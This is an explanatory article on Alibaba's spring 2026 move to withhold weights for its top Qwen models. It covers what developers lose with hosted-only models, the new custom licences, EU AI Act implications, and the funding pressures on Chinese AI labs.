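# What Chinese labs' closing of flagship models means for the open-weight ecosystem

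## What Alibaba closed in April 2026 and what it kept open

Qwen is a family of AI models made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Most are large language models, which take in text, and often images, audio or video, and write text or code. Since 2023 Alibaba has released many of them for anyone to download, run and modify. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud counted more than 400 of these downloadable models, over a billion downloads, and more than 200,000 models that outside developers had built from them. Virtual Uncle's *Alibaba Just Killed the Thing That Made Qwen Matter* gives far lower figures for the same spring (300 million downloads and 113,000 variations), so the exact scale is uncertain. The article still ranks Qwen first in the world among downloadable families, ahead of Meta's Llama.

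In the spring of 2026 Alibaba stopped offering its strongest new models for download. Between 30 March and 20 April it launched Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, all of which customers could use only through Alibaba's own servers. In the same weeks it released two smaller models for download. Commentators saw this as a shift in Chinese AI strategy that mattered for developers who build on Qwen, American policy on downloadable models and competition between the two countries. Alibaba then published the weights of its top model in August 2026 but withheld those of the next one in November. Much of the argument depends on exactly what Alibaba closed in April, which many reports got wrong.

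### Weights, licences and size

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text until the model predicts the text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, or study its internals. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and use their number, in billions (B) or trillions (T), as a rough measure of a model's size.

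An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. People often call such models open source, which is a larger claim. Open-source software lets anyone read and change the code it is built from, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code. Alibaba Cloud described one of its April releases as "fully open-source", but what it offered for download was the weights. "Open-weight" is the safer term and fits every downloadable model discussed here.

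In April 2026 all of Qwen's open-weight models came under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, alter and sell what they download, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices. Because the licence is irrevocable, Alibaba could not recall the models it had already released, even if it declined to publish the next one.

The maker of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers. They usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Alibaba also sells API access to its open models, so a model with an API may be open or closed.

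Most of the larger Qwen models use a design called mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a routing component picks a handful of experts and skips the rest. The machine has to store all of the model's parameters, known as total parameters, but uses only some of them, the active parameters, to process any one token. Both numbers appear in the name of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba opened in February 2026 and which has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Its model card, the documentation page that accompanies the download, lists 512 experts, eleven of which work on any given token, ten chosen by the router and one that always runs.

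The model therefore uses about 4 per cent of its parameters on each token, so it needs little computing for its size, but it still needs a great deal of memory. Its 397 billion weights take up roughly 794 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the actual download at 807 gigabytes. Qwen's instructions for running the model spread it over eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Few individuals own such a machine, but many companies can rent one. A dense model, by contrast, uses every parameter on every token. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so it does about nine times as much computing per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that is larger on disk.

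### Where the line ran before April

Alibaba uses two sets of names for its models, which causes some of the confusion. On its cloud service, models are named by tier. Max is the largest and most capable of a generation, Plus comes next, and Flash is the fast, cheap one. The downloadable models have their size in the name, and some are much smaller than any of the tiers, small enough to run on a laptop. Strictly, a "flagship" is the most capable model a lab offers at a given time. At Alibaba that is usually Max, although the company has used the word more loosely.

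Before April 2026, Alibaba kept Max closed and released the tiers below it as open models. Qwen's release log on GitHub, a code-sharing site, lists the open 397B model on 16 February 2026. Three open mid-sized models (122B, 35B and 27B) followed on 24 February, and four small ones, from 9B down to 0.8B and also open, on 2 March.

Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba sold as a hosted product from the same day in February, was in substance the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Qwen's model card describes Plus as the hosted version of that model with extra production features. Willison first described the launch as two models, "one open weights, one proprietary", but he also quotes Junyang Lin, a Qwen researcher, to the same effect as the model card, and he got drawings of similar quality when he asked both for a pelican on a bicycle. The research group Epoch AI lists the model as *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted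 397B-A17B)*.

Qwen3.5-Plus added to the downloadable version a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens and built-in tools such as web search. The downloadable version handles 262,144 tokens by default and about a million after a change of settings. A company could therefore have run nearly all of Qwen3.5-Plus on its own servers, but would have had to supply the tools itself. Flash was also a hosted version of an open model; Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* matches it to the open 35B model.

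Max had no downloadable counterpart, but in February 2026 outside developers lost surprisingly little as a result, judging by the scores in Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Qwen3.5*. It compares the open 397B model with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the version of the closed Max that reasons at length before it answers. The open model scored higher on most of the language tests. It scored 76.4 against 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and 52.5 against 22.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The closed model led mainly in competition mathematics (98.0 against 94.8 on one contest set). These are Alibaba's own measurements, but the company had no obvious reason to favor the model it gave away over the one it sold. The same announcement calls Qwen3.5-Plus "our flagship model". For about six weeks, then, the best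 Qwen model for most purposes was one that anybody could download.

### Three closed releases and two open ones

Qwen3.5-Omni came first. Virtual Uncle dates its release to 30 March 2026. It is an omni model, which means a single network handles text, images, sound and video. It has "hundreds of billions of parameters", according to *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Qwen3.5-Omni*, and Alibaba trained it on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. Alibaba did not publish its weights, although it had published those of the previous generation, Qwen3-Omni, in September 2025.

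Three days later, Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced Qwen3.6-Plus in a press release dated 2 April, which placed the model in its "flagship series". Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) describes it as the third proprietary model in a week, counting two versions of Omni separately. The main improvement was in agentic coding, in which the model plans and carries out many programming steps by itself. Alibaba Cloud's technical announcement, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, gives no parameter count and does not link to any weights. Customers could access the model through Model Studio, Alibaba's API platform.

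The same announcement promised to open "smaller-scale variants" within days. In a companion article for business readers, Alibaba Cloud committed to keep supporting the open-source community with "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". Alibaba thus told developers that day which models they could expect to download. Plus was not among them, and Alibaba did not suggest that its weights would follow later. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* attributes the change to a wish for more revenue from business customers.

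Alibaba kept the promise two weeks later, on 16 April, when it released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* identifies it as the first open-weight model of the 3.6 series. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Alibaba also sells it by API as qwen3.6-flash, so the Flash tier still had an open-weight version, as it had in February.

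Alibaba previewed its next top model on Monday 20 April, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* describes it as "our next proprietary model" and reports gains over Qwen3.6-Plus on a range of tests, including 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 9.9 on SkillsBench. Qwen released Qwen3.6-27B on Hugging Face on 22 April. It titled the announcement "Flagship-Level Coding in a 27B Dense Model", evidently to keep people from seeing its open models as second-rate.

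The open models still scored below the closed ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 57.3 per cent, according to Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026), while Alibaba's table lists 49.5 for the open 35B model. Both figures come from Alibaba's own tests, and small differences in set-up can move such scores by a few points, so the gap is approximate. Still, in February there had been no clear gap of this kind, and the open model had led on many tests.

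### An old practice, reported as new

Alibaba had already kept a flagship closed before April 2026. It launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025, offered it only by API and in the Qwen chat application, and has never released the weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* describes it as the company's largest and most capable model to date, with over a trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* lists it as a closed-weights model of 24 September 2025. Many accounts of April 2026 nonetheless describe a historic first. Doolpa wrongly says the new flagship was closed "for the first time in the Qwen series' history", and Virtual Uncle wrongly says Qwen3.5-Omni was closed "unlike every Qwen model before it".

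Qwen3-Max was not the first closed Max model either. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Max, had also been available only by chat and API, as the technical primer *Alibaba Qwen 2.5* records. Yet Open Source For You (2025) had already described the Qwen3-Max preview, released earlier the same month, as a departure from the lab's open tradition and "a major strategic shift". The newsletter The Batch has given two dates for when the practice began. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says top-tier Qwen models have been closed "since late 2025", while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says Alibaba withheld the weights of every Max model from the start of the line in January 2025 until August 2026. The earlier date is the one to use because it fits the evidence on Qwen2.5-Max.

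The mistake persisted as late as November 2026, when *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted that model with "earlier Qwen flagships", although only one earlier Max had been open.

The mistake is understandable, because "flagship" can mean either the Max tier or whichever model Alibaba was calling its flagship at the time. The Max models had been closed for well over a year by April 2026. But Alibaba's flagship in February was Qwen3.5-Plus, and its weights were on Hugging Face. A developer who had downloaded them and went looking for the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, the flagship of 2 April, would not have found them there.

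The change in the tier just below Max was new in April. The largest open general-purpose model had 235 billion parameters in the Qwen3 generation of 2025 and 397 billion in Qwen3.5, when it had roughly caught up with the closed Max. In Qwen3.6, as of the end of April, it had 35 billion. The Omni line also moved from open to closed in the same weeks, and it included the newest Qwen models that could listen and speak. Alibaba had always kept something closed at the very top, but now it was keeping its large models closed as a class, and Flash was the highest open tier.

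Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality across generations. On Alibaba's figures, the open 35B model from April was only three points behind the 397B model from February on SWE-bench Verified (73.4 against 76.4). Everything Alibaba had already published stayed available under the same licence, so developers who used the 397B model could keep using it, but they had no open successor of that size to move to.

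The table lists the April releases alongside those before and after them. LabIndex, a site that tracks AI labs, and Digital Applied (2026) both date Qwen3.7-Max to 20 May. The Batch dates the launch of Qwen3.8-Max to 2 August, while Quartz (2026) dates it to Monday, 3 August; Alibaba released the weights within days. The date for Qwen4-Max is its general release date, from TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), and its size is from PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

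| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80B, 3B active | Open |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1T | Closed |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (hosted as Qwen3.5-Plus) | 397B, 17B active | Open |
| 24 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B | 27B to 122B | Open |
| 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | 0.8B to 9B | Open |
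| 30 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | Hundreds of billions | Closed |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Not published | Closed |
| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (hosted as Qwen3.6-Flash) | 35B, 3B active | Open |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Not published | Closed |
| 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27B, dense | Open |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Not published | Closed |
| 2–3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4T, 95B active | Open (text only, custom licence) |
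| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Open |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4T, 71B active | Closed |

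## What developers lose when a model is offered only as a hosted service

On 2 April, developers could use Qwen3.6-Plus through Alibaba's API but could not download its weights. For many products, API access is enough, and it spares developers from maintaining the processors. People who want to do more with a model than send it requests do lose something, and how much depends on what they want to do.

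### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on new examples so that it does a particular job better, such as drafting letters in a company's house style. The training program compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this thousands of times. Full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, takes far more memory than running the model because the program must also store each weight's latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two for running the model. For the 397B Qwen3.5, this comes to about 6.4 terabytes, which would fill the GPU memory of ten servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each.

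Many developers therefore train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's original ones. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds a correction BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling constant). Training changes only A and B, and r is small, often between 8 and 64. For example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights, while its adapter with r = 16 has 262,144, about 0.4 per cent as many.

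An adapter is cheap to train and small enough to email, but it works only with the model it was trained on, because BA is a correction to one particular W. An adapter for the 397B model does not fit the 27B model, whose matrices have different shapes. It would fit a successor with matrices of the same shape, but the weights it was trained to correct would have changed. A developer can carry only the training examples and the tests from one model to the next.

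On its GitHub page, Qwen recommends several free fine-tuning programs, including Unsloth and Llama-Factory. They all require downloaded weights, so developers can't use them to fine-tune Qwen3.6-Plus, which is available only as a hosted service.

Weights also help with distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 248,000 tokens in Qwen3.8). A developer with the weights can train the small model to match all of those probabilities. An API customer typically sees the chosen token and at most a few runners-up, which gives the small model much less information to learn from. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicts that distilled descendants will be one of the main benefits of an open flagship, since few teams can run the flagship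 itself.

### Fitting it on one's own machines

Developers who cannot afford enough memory for a model can shrink it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A typical method divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scale factor per block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale. Four bits allow sixteen steps. Rounding errors usually do little harm at eight bits and more as the number of bits falls.

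The memory for the weights alone is simple arithmetic: the number of parameters times the bytes for each.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 794 GB | About 199 GB |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 4.8 TB | 1.2 TB |

A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory. The 27B model fits on one of those chips at 16 bits, and on a good laptop at four bits. The 397B model is too big for the server at 16 bits, but at eight bits it takes 397 GB, which leaves room for the working memory used to process text. The 2.4T model, whose weights Alibaba released in August, does not fit even at four bits. Two servers would hold it at that precision, with 80 GB left for everything else.

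Developers cannot make smaller versions of a model that is available only through an API. Alibaba has published some smaller versions of its open models itself. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* describes an eight-bit edition of what was then one of the largest open Qwen models. Outsiders usually compress models further. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes running that 125B model, which Alibaba opened in August, on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine from Nvidia. Its weights would take 250 GB at 16 bits, but he used versions of 72.5 and 78.9 GB made by Unsloth, and both could still draw a pelican on a bicycle.

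Running a model locally also keeps the data local. A hospital can process patient records with a downloaded model on a machine with no internet connection, whereas an API customer has to send the text to the host and trust the host's promises about what happens to it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts this control over data among the main attractions of open weights, for hobbyists and large firms alike, and argues that such practical advantages can outweigh slightly lower raw performance. If this is right, developers who chose Qwen for its openness will not always switch to a better closed model.

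### Fixing a version, looking inside it and choosing a host

A downloaded model does not change, so a developer who has spent weeks testing one for a medical or legal product can run that exact version for years, and a researcher can repeat an experiment on it. The maker of a hosted model can replace it or switch it off, and governments can restrict access to it. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site about Europe's demand for Chinese models, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The government later withdrew the measure. European companies concluded that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight, which the article gives as one reason they turned to Chinese open weights. A closed Qwen model exposes them to the same risk from the Chinese government.

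Access to a model's internals matters mostly to researchers. With the weights, they can record what each layer computes, switch parts off to see what breaks, or look for behaviour that the maker trained in and did not mention. Through an API, they can only compare the model's inputs with its outputs. This is a loss for safety research and auditing, though few companies building products on Qwen would notice it.

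More developers would notice the loss of competing hosts. Any company with the right hardware can serve an open model, subject to its licence, so customers who don't want to own GPUs can still compare hosts on price, location and privacy. On its *Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* page, Opper, a company that routes requests to many models, offers that model from a host in Norway at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.45 per million output tokens, and advertises that the host retains no customer data. A European firm can therefore rent access to a Qwen model without using Alibaba's servers. With Qwen3.6-Plus, by contrast, Alibaba decided the price, the privacy terms and where the model ran.

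### What Alibaba's service offers instead

An API can restore some of what developers lose. Alibaba has put dates in the names of some closed models, such as Qwen-VL-Max-2025-08-13, which appears in a ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. Customers can use a dated name to keep calling the same version for as long as Alibaba runs it. A host can also fine-tune a model on examples a customer uploads, then serve the result. Where Alibaba offers this for a closed model, the customer gets the adapted behaviour but cannot take the adapted weights elsewhere. Developers using a hosted service still cannot quantise the model, run it offline, access its internals or choose among hosts.

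The hosted version of a model is sometimes the better product. According to Qwen's model card for the open 2.4T model, only the hosted Qwen3.8-Max has image and video input, a mode that answers without reasoning first, a default context window of a million tokens, and built-in tools. Alibaba can therefore publish a flagship model's weights while reserving some of its features for the hosted service.

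Closing a flagship model can affect companies that build on its weights more than companies that use it as a hosted service. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal, according to Huxiu. If that software calls models on Alibaba's cloud, Siemens can switch to a closed Qwen with little trouble. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, built its own model on Qwen (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, The Next Web). A company that does this needs new weights whenever it wants a better base model.

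### Old copies and new licences

Developers could keep the Qwen models they had already downloaded and, under Apache 2.0, share copies, so the 397B model would stay in circulation even if Alibaba removed it from Hugging Face. But these models' training data stops at some date, so it doesn't cover later laws or software libraries, and rivals with newer models can pull ahead within months. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, Alibaba's table in Qwen's model card shows 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, and 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, released in August. Developers can fine-tune an old model or paste current documents into the prompt, but neither is likely to add that much general ability.

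When Alibaba opened larger models again in August 2026, it did so on narrower terms. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* had reported the plan beforehand, and noted that companies had until then generally run Qwen on their own machines without paying. Only the small model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept Apache 2.0. The two larger ones came with licences that Alibaba wrote itself:

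- **Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B** has a custom licence. Companies whose product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Those that run a "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" business need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months in a row, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Internal use is exempt.
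- **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** has the Qwen Community License 1.0. The rule on credit is the same, but the two kinds of business need a separate licence before any commercial use, however small their revenue. Internal use is exempt here too, as long as no third party gets access to the model or its outputs.

Oddly, then, the smaller of the two has the stricter terms.

Who is affected depends on the licence's definitions. In the text of the Community License that a user posted on Qwen's Hugging Face page, "model as a service" means giving others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs. An "AI work assistant" is a stand-alone product mainly for coding or office work. That excludes single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and assistants that are a feature of a larger product. Most companies that build on Qwen are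 in neither business, so eWeek overstates the reach of the $50 million limit when it argues that growing customers of the small model will "inevitably" hit it when they move up to the large one. A retailer with billions in revenue could run the 2.4T model in its shopping assistant, and its only obligation to Alibaba would be an on-screen credit.

If a hosting company needs Alibaba's permission to serve a model, Alibaba can limit how many companies compete with its own API. Open weights are useful to people without GPUs because hosts compete on price, and that competition would then depend partly on Alibaba's willingness to allow it.

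Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the custom licence a departure from the Apache era. That era was short, at least for large models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which covered Qwen2.5-72B, required a separate licence for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba moved its large models to Apache 2.0 with Qwen3 in 2025. The new licences may also be less permanent, because the posted text of the Community License lacks Apache 2.0's statement that the grant is irrevocable.

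### What follows under the EU AI Act

The licence also affects how European law treats a model. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the market. Constantin points out that Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from two of these duties, both on documentation, but Recital 103 denies the exemption to components that their makers monetise. The article concludes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify for the exemption.

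The European Commission's guidelines support this reading. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including thresholds on the number of users and requiring a commercial licence for certain uses. A licence may still require users to credit the maker. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission treats dual licensing, where some users get a model free and others must pay, as monetisation. Both custom licences seem to be disqualified on these grounds, but Apache 2.0 is not.

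The licence may not matter for the 2.4T model, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the 2.4T model, with 95 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Qwen3.8, but developers now often train large models on more than that. Flash-Next has only 6 billion active parameters and would need about 280 trillion tokens to pass the threshold, so the licence probably determines whether it is exempt.

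If the exemption fails, Alibaba would have to write technical documentation and supply some of it to companies that build on the model. This would help those companies if Alibaba complied. They become providers themselves only if they modify a model heavily. According to WilmerHale, the usual threshold is a third of the compute used for the original model. If outsiders don't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Fine-tuning the 397B Qwen3.5 on 100 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, less than one three-thousandth of the lower threshold.

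### A hypothetical firm in April 2026

Suppose an insurer trained a LoRA adapter for the 397B Qwen3.5 in March, using 100 million tokens of old claims letters. Because the letters contain medical details, it runs the model in its own building, at eight bits on one server with eight 80 GB chips. In April it wants the next version of the model. This example is hypothetical but uses real models and licences.

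The firm could keep its current setup. Everything still works, and the 397B model still scores slightly higher on software repairs than the new open 35B model. The disadvantage of staying is small in April and grows with every release the firm cannot use.

It could switch to the smaller Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both under Apache 2.0. The old adapter would not work with either model. Training a new one on the same letters would take hours, and checking the results would take longer. The 27B model needs so little memory that the server could run eight copies, one per chip, but because it is dense, it does more computing per token than the 397B model. The 35B model does far less than either and would be much faster. Only a trial can show whether either of the small models writes equally good letters. A small model generally stores fewer facts than a large one, but drafting claims letters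 is narrow work, the kind for which fine-tuning helps most.

Renting Qwen3.6-Plus by API would give the firm the strongest of the new Qwen models available that week, with no hardware to maintain. It would also mean sending medical details to Alibaba, which the firm had bought a server to avoid. The firm could not use its adapter with the hosted model. Instead, it could put instructions and a few sample letters into each request, or pay for hosted fine-tuning if Alibaba offered it for that model.

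The last choice is another lab's open model, but the firm would need to check the licence first. BestHub, a Chinese developer site, reports that Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, requires prominent labelling above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, which an insurer could accept. MiniMax M2.7, from another Chinese lab, requires written permission for any commercial use, including running a fine-tuned version. The firm would also need a new adapter, new prompts and a full round of tests. Companies do switch models when the savings are large. Huxiu reports that Lindy, an AI company, moved entirely from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and cut its running costs by about 95 per cent.

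In April, the sensible course for this firm is to keep its current model and test the 27B model alongside it. The firm can't use the API because its data includes medical details, and switching to another model family would take the most work for an uncertain gain. A firm with less sensitive data and no server of its own could reasonably rent Qwen3.6-Plus and hardly notice that the weights were unavailable.

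By the end of August, the insurer would have had new open models to consider, but no direct replacement for the one it runs. According to Constantin, Qwen3.7-Plus has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, exactly the size of the firm's current model. But Qwen's log of open releases lists no 3.7 model of any size. The firm could step down to Qwen3.8-27B, or to the 125B Flash-Next, which fits on its server at full precision and whose licence permits an insurance claims assistant. To step up to the 2.4T model, it would have to buy a second server and run the model at four bits.

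## The view that Chinese labs can no longer afford to give flagships away

Within days of Alibaba's April releases, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that Chinese labs were closing their best models because they needed to make money. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese models were worse than the best American ones, and the labs won users abroad by giving their models away. After DeepSeek became famous around the world for an open model in January 2025, its rivals spent the rest of the year trying to match it. By the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk argues, the excitement had worn off and the labs still had to pay for chips. ChinaTalk expected them to keep releasing small open models, which help them find customers overseas and in robotics, but argued that these models could not bring in enough money to pay for data centres that draw a gigawatt of power.

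The argument works only if a flagship costs more than a lab can earn from it and neither investors nor the state will cover the loss. Publishing the weights must also reduce the lab's sales, because otherwise it would gain nothing by withholding them. ChinaTalk gives figures for the shortage of money but mostly assumes the lost sales.

### Training bills and revenue

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around 200 million, evidently in US dollars. A lab also pays for failed experiments and researchers' salaries, so its total costs are higher.

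Zhipu, the Beijing lab known abroad as Z.ai, has the most useful accounts because it is a listed company that sells little besides its models. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), notes on the company's 2025 earnings call, reports revenue of RMB 724 million for that year, 132 per cent more than in 2024. After the direct costs of serving customers, Zhipu had a gross profit of RMB 297 million. It spent RMB 3.18 billion on research and development, 45 per cent more than in 2024 and over ten times its gross profit.

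Dolphin Research counts a lab's research spending in one year as the cost of the models it sells the next. By this measure, Zhipu's 2025 revenue covered about 33 per cent of its 2024 research spending. The ratio has probably improved since. Caixin Global (2026) reported revenue of RMB 954 million for the first half of 2026, almost 400 per cent more than a year earlier. If the second half only matches the first, 2026 revenue will equal 60 per cent of 2025 research spending, though some of that revenue has to pay for running the models. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that listed in Hong Kong in the same week as Zhipu, was in a similar position. The South China Morning Post's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $79 million, and ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* reports a loss of $512 million in the first nine months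 of that year.

These labs spend far more on models than they earn from them, and the gap is too wide for closing the models to have filled it soon. If Zhipu had closed all its models in 2025 and doubled its gross profit as a result, it would still have been about RMB 2.6 billion short of its research spending. Investors would have had to fund most of that spending either way.

### Investors and the state

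ChinaTalk's strongest evidence is its comparison with American funding. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million helped Alibaba get started, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI and about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. Western venture capital is six times the size of China's, and ChinaTalk says it goes only to American labs.

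The Chinese state has invested hundreds of billions in chip hardware but, according to ChinaTalk, has only begun to support labs. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 calls for promoting open-source systems, and party newspapers have used "open source" as a metaphor for China's whole approach to development. But ChinaTalk found no comparable state funding for open source and would be "very surprised" if the state paid the billions that open flagships need. In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to raise more money for AI, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's account.

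Still, capital was less scarce than ChinaTalk's description of "underwhelming valuations" suggests. On 1 April, Zhipu had a market value of HK$408 billion and MiniMax HK$332 billion, and both share prices had more than quintupled since January. At that price, Zhipu could in principle have raised about US$520 million, five times its 2025 revenue, by selling new shares equal to 1 per cent of the company. The opportunity might not last. Jose Maria Macedo, founder of the research firm Delphi Digital, wrote on X that investors were paying about 400 times revenue partly because the two companies were the only way to bet on Chinese AI, and that new listings would shrink the premium.

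DeepSeek's prospects changed even faster. In April it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of just over $10 billion. By late August it was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, according to Nolan (2026). Raising $7.4 billion would be huge for a Chinese lab, though it is less than a tenth of what Son alone has put into OpenAI. Chinese labs do have less money than their American rivals, but a well-regarded one could hope to raise enough for several flagships.

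A shortage of capital can also be a reason to keep models open. Fortune (2026) lists tighter capital and a smaller domestic profit pool among the reasons Chinese companies lean towards open source. Free weights are cheap marketing, and a lab that cannot afford enough chips to serve users worldwide can let other people run its model on their own chips.

### Who gets paid for the hosting

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on training and tries to recover it by charging 20 cents more per million tokens than it costs to serve them. It has to sell a quadrillion tokens to break even. A hosting company that downloads the same weights has no training costs to recover, so it can charge up to 20 cents less without losing money. If the lab matches the full 20-cent cut, it never recovers its investment.

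On 17 April, the South China Morning Post described such price competition as a limit on the open strategy. Alibaba's cloud margins were in single digits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had margins of 40 to 50 per cent, which the newspaper attributed to their exclusive control over running their models. The comparison is probably unfair to Alibaba, because its figure is the profit of a whole cloud business, while the American figures look like gross margins, which exclude research costs. Zhipu had a gross margin of 41 per cent in 2025, when its leading models were open.

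Zhipu also raised prices while giving its flagship model, GLM-5, away. It increased its API prices by 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and the volume of requests rose by 400 per cent, even though anyone could download GLM-5's weights from February. Rival hosts would normally have undercut Zhipu, but they needed chips to do so, and chips were scarce. Zhipu's managers said on the earnings call that demand exceeded what they could serve and that leading model vendors everywhere had the same problem. Sources at the labs gave a similar account to the newsletter writer aiproem in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*. One compared the price rises to a distiller's move from erguotou, a cheap spirit, to Moutai, a luxury one, because some customers would leave but margins would be much better. The danger from rival hosts may therefore be small during a chip shortage and grow when it ends.

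Closing a model lets a lab collect revenue when other companies host it. From March 2026, Zhipu explored deals in which overseas hosting companies would offer its closed models and pay it a share of the revenue from each request. The hosts would supply the chips, which Zhipu lacked. A host that can download a model under a permissive licence has no reason to agree to such terms.

Alibaba has another way to profit from free weights, because it rents out the computers that people run them on. When asked at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025 how the company made money by being so generous, its chairman, Joe Tsai, replied, "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer." The money came from cloud services, which he compared to a hotel, where guests rent a room and pay extra for room service rather than build the place themselves. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source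 AI* (2026), published two months before the April closings, Tsai said that pure model developers struggle to make money from open models, while companies like Alibaba and Google can earn from other parts of their business.

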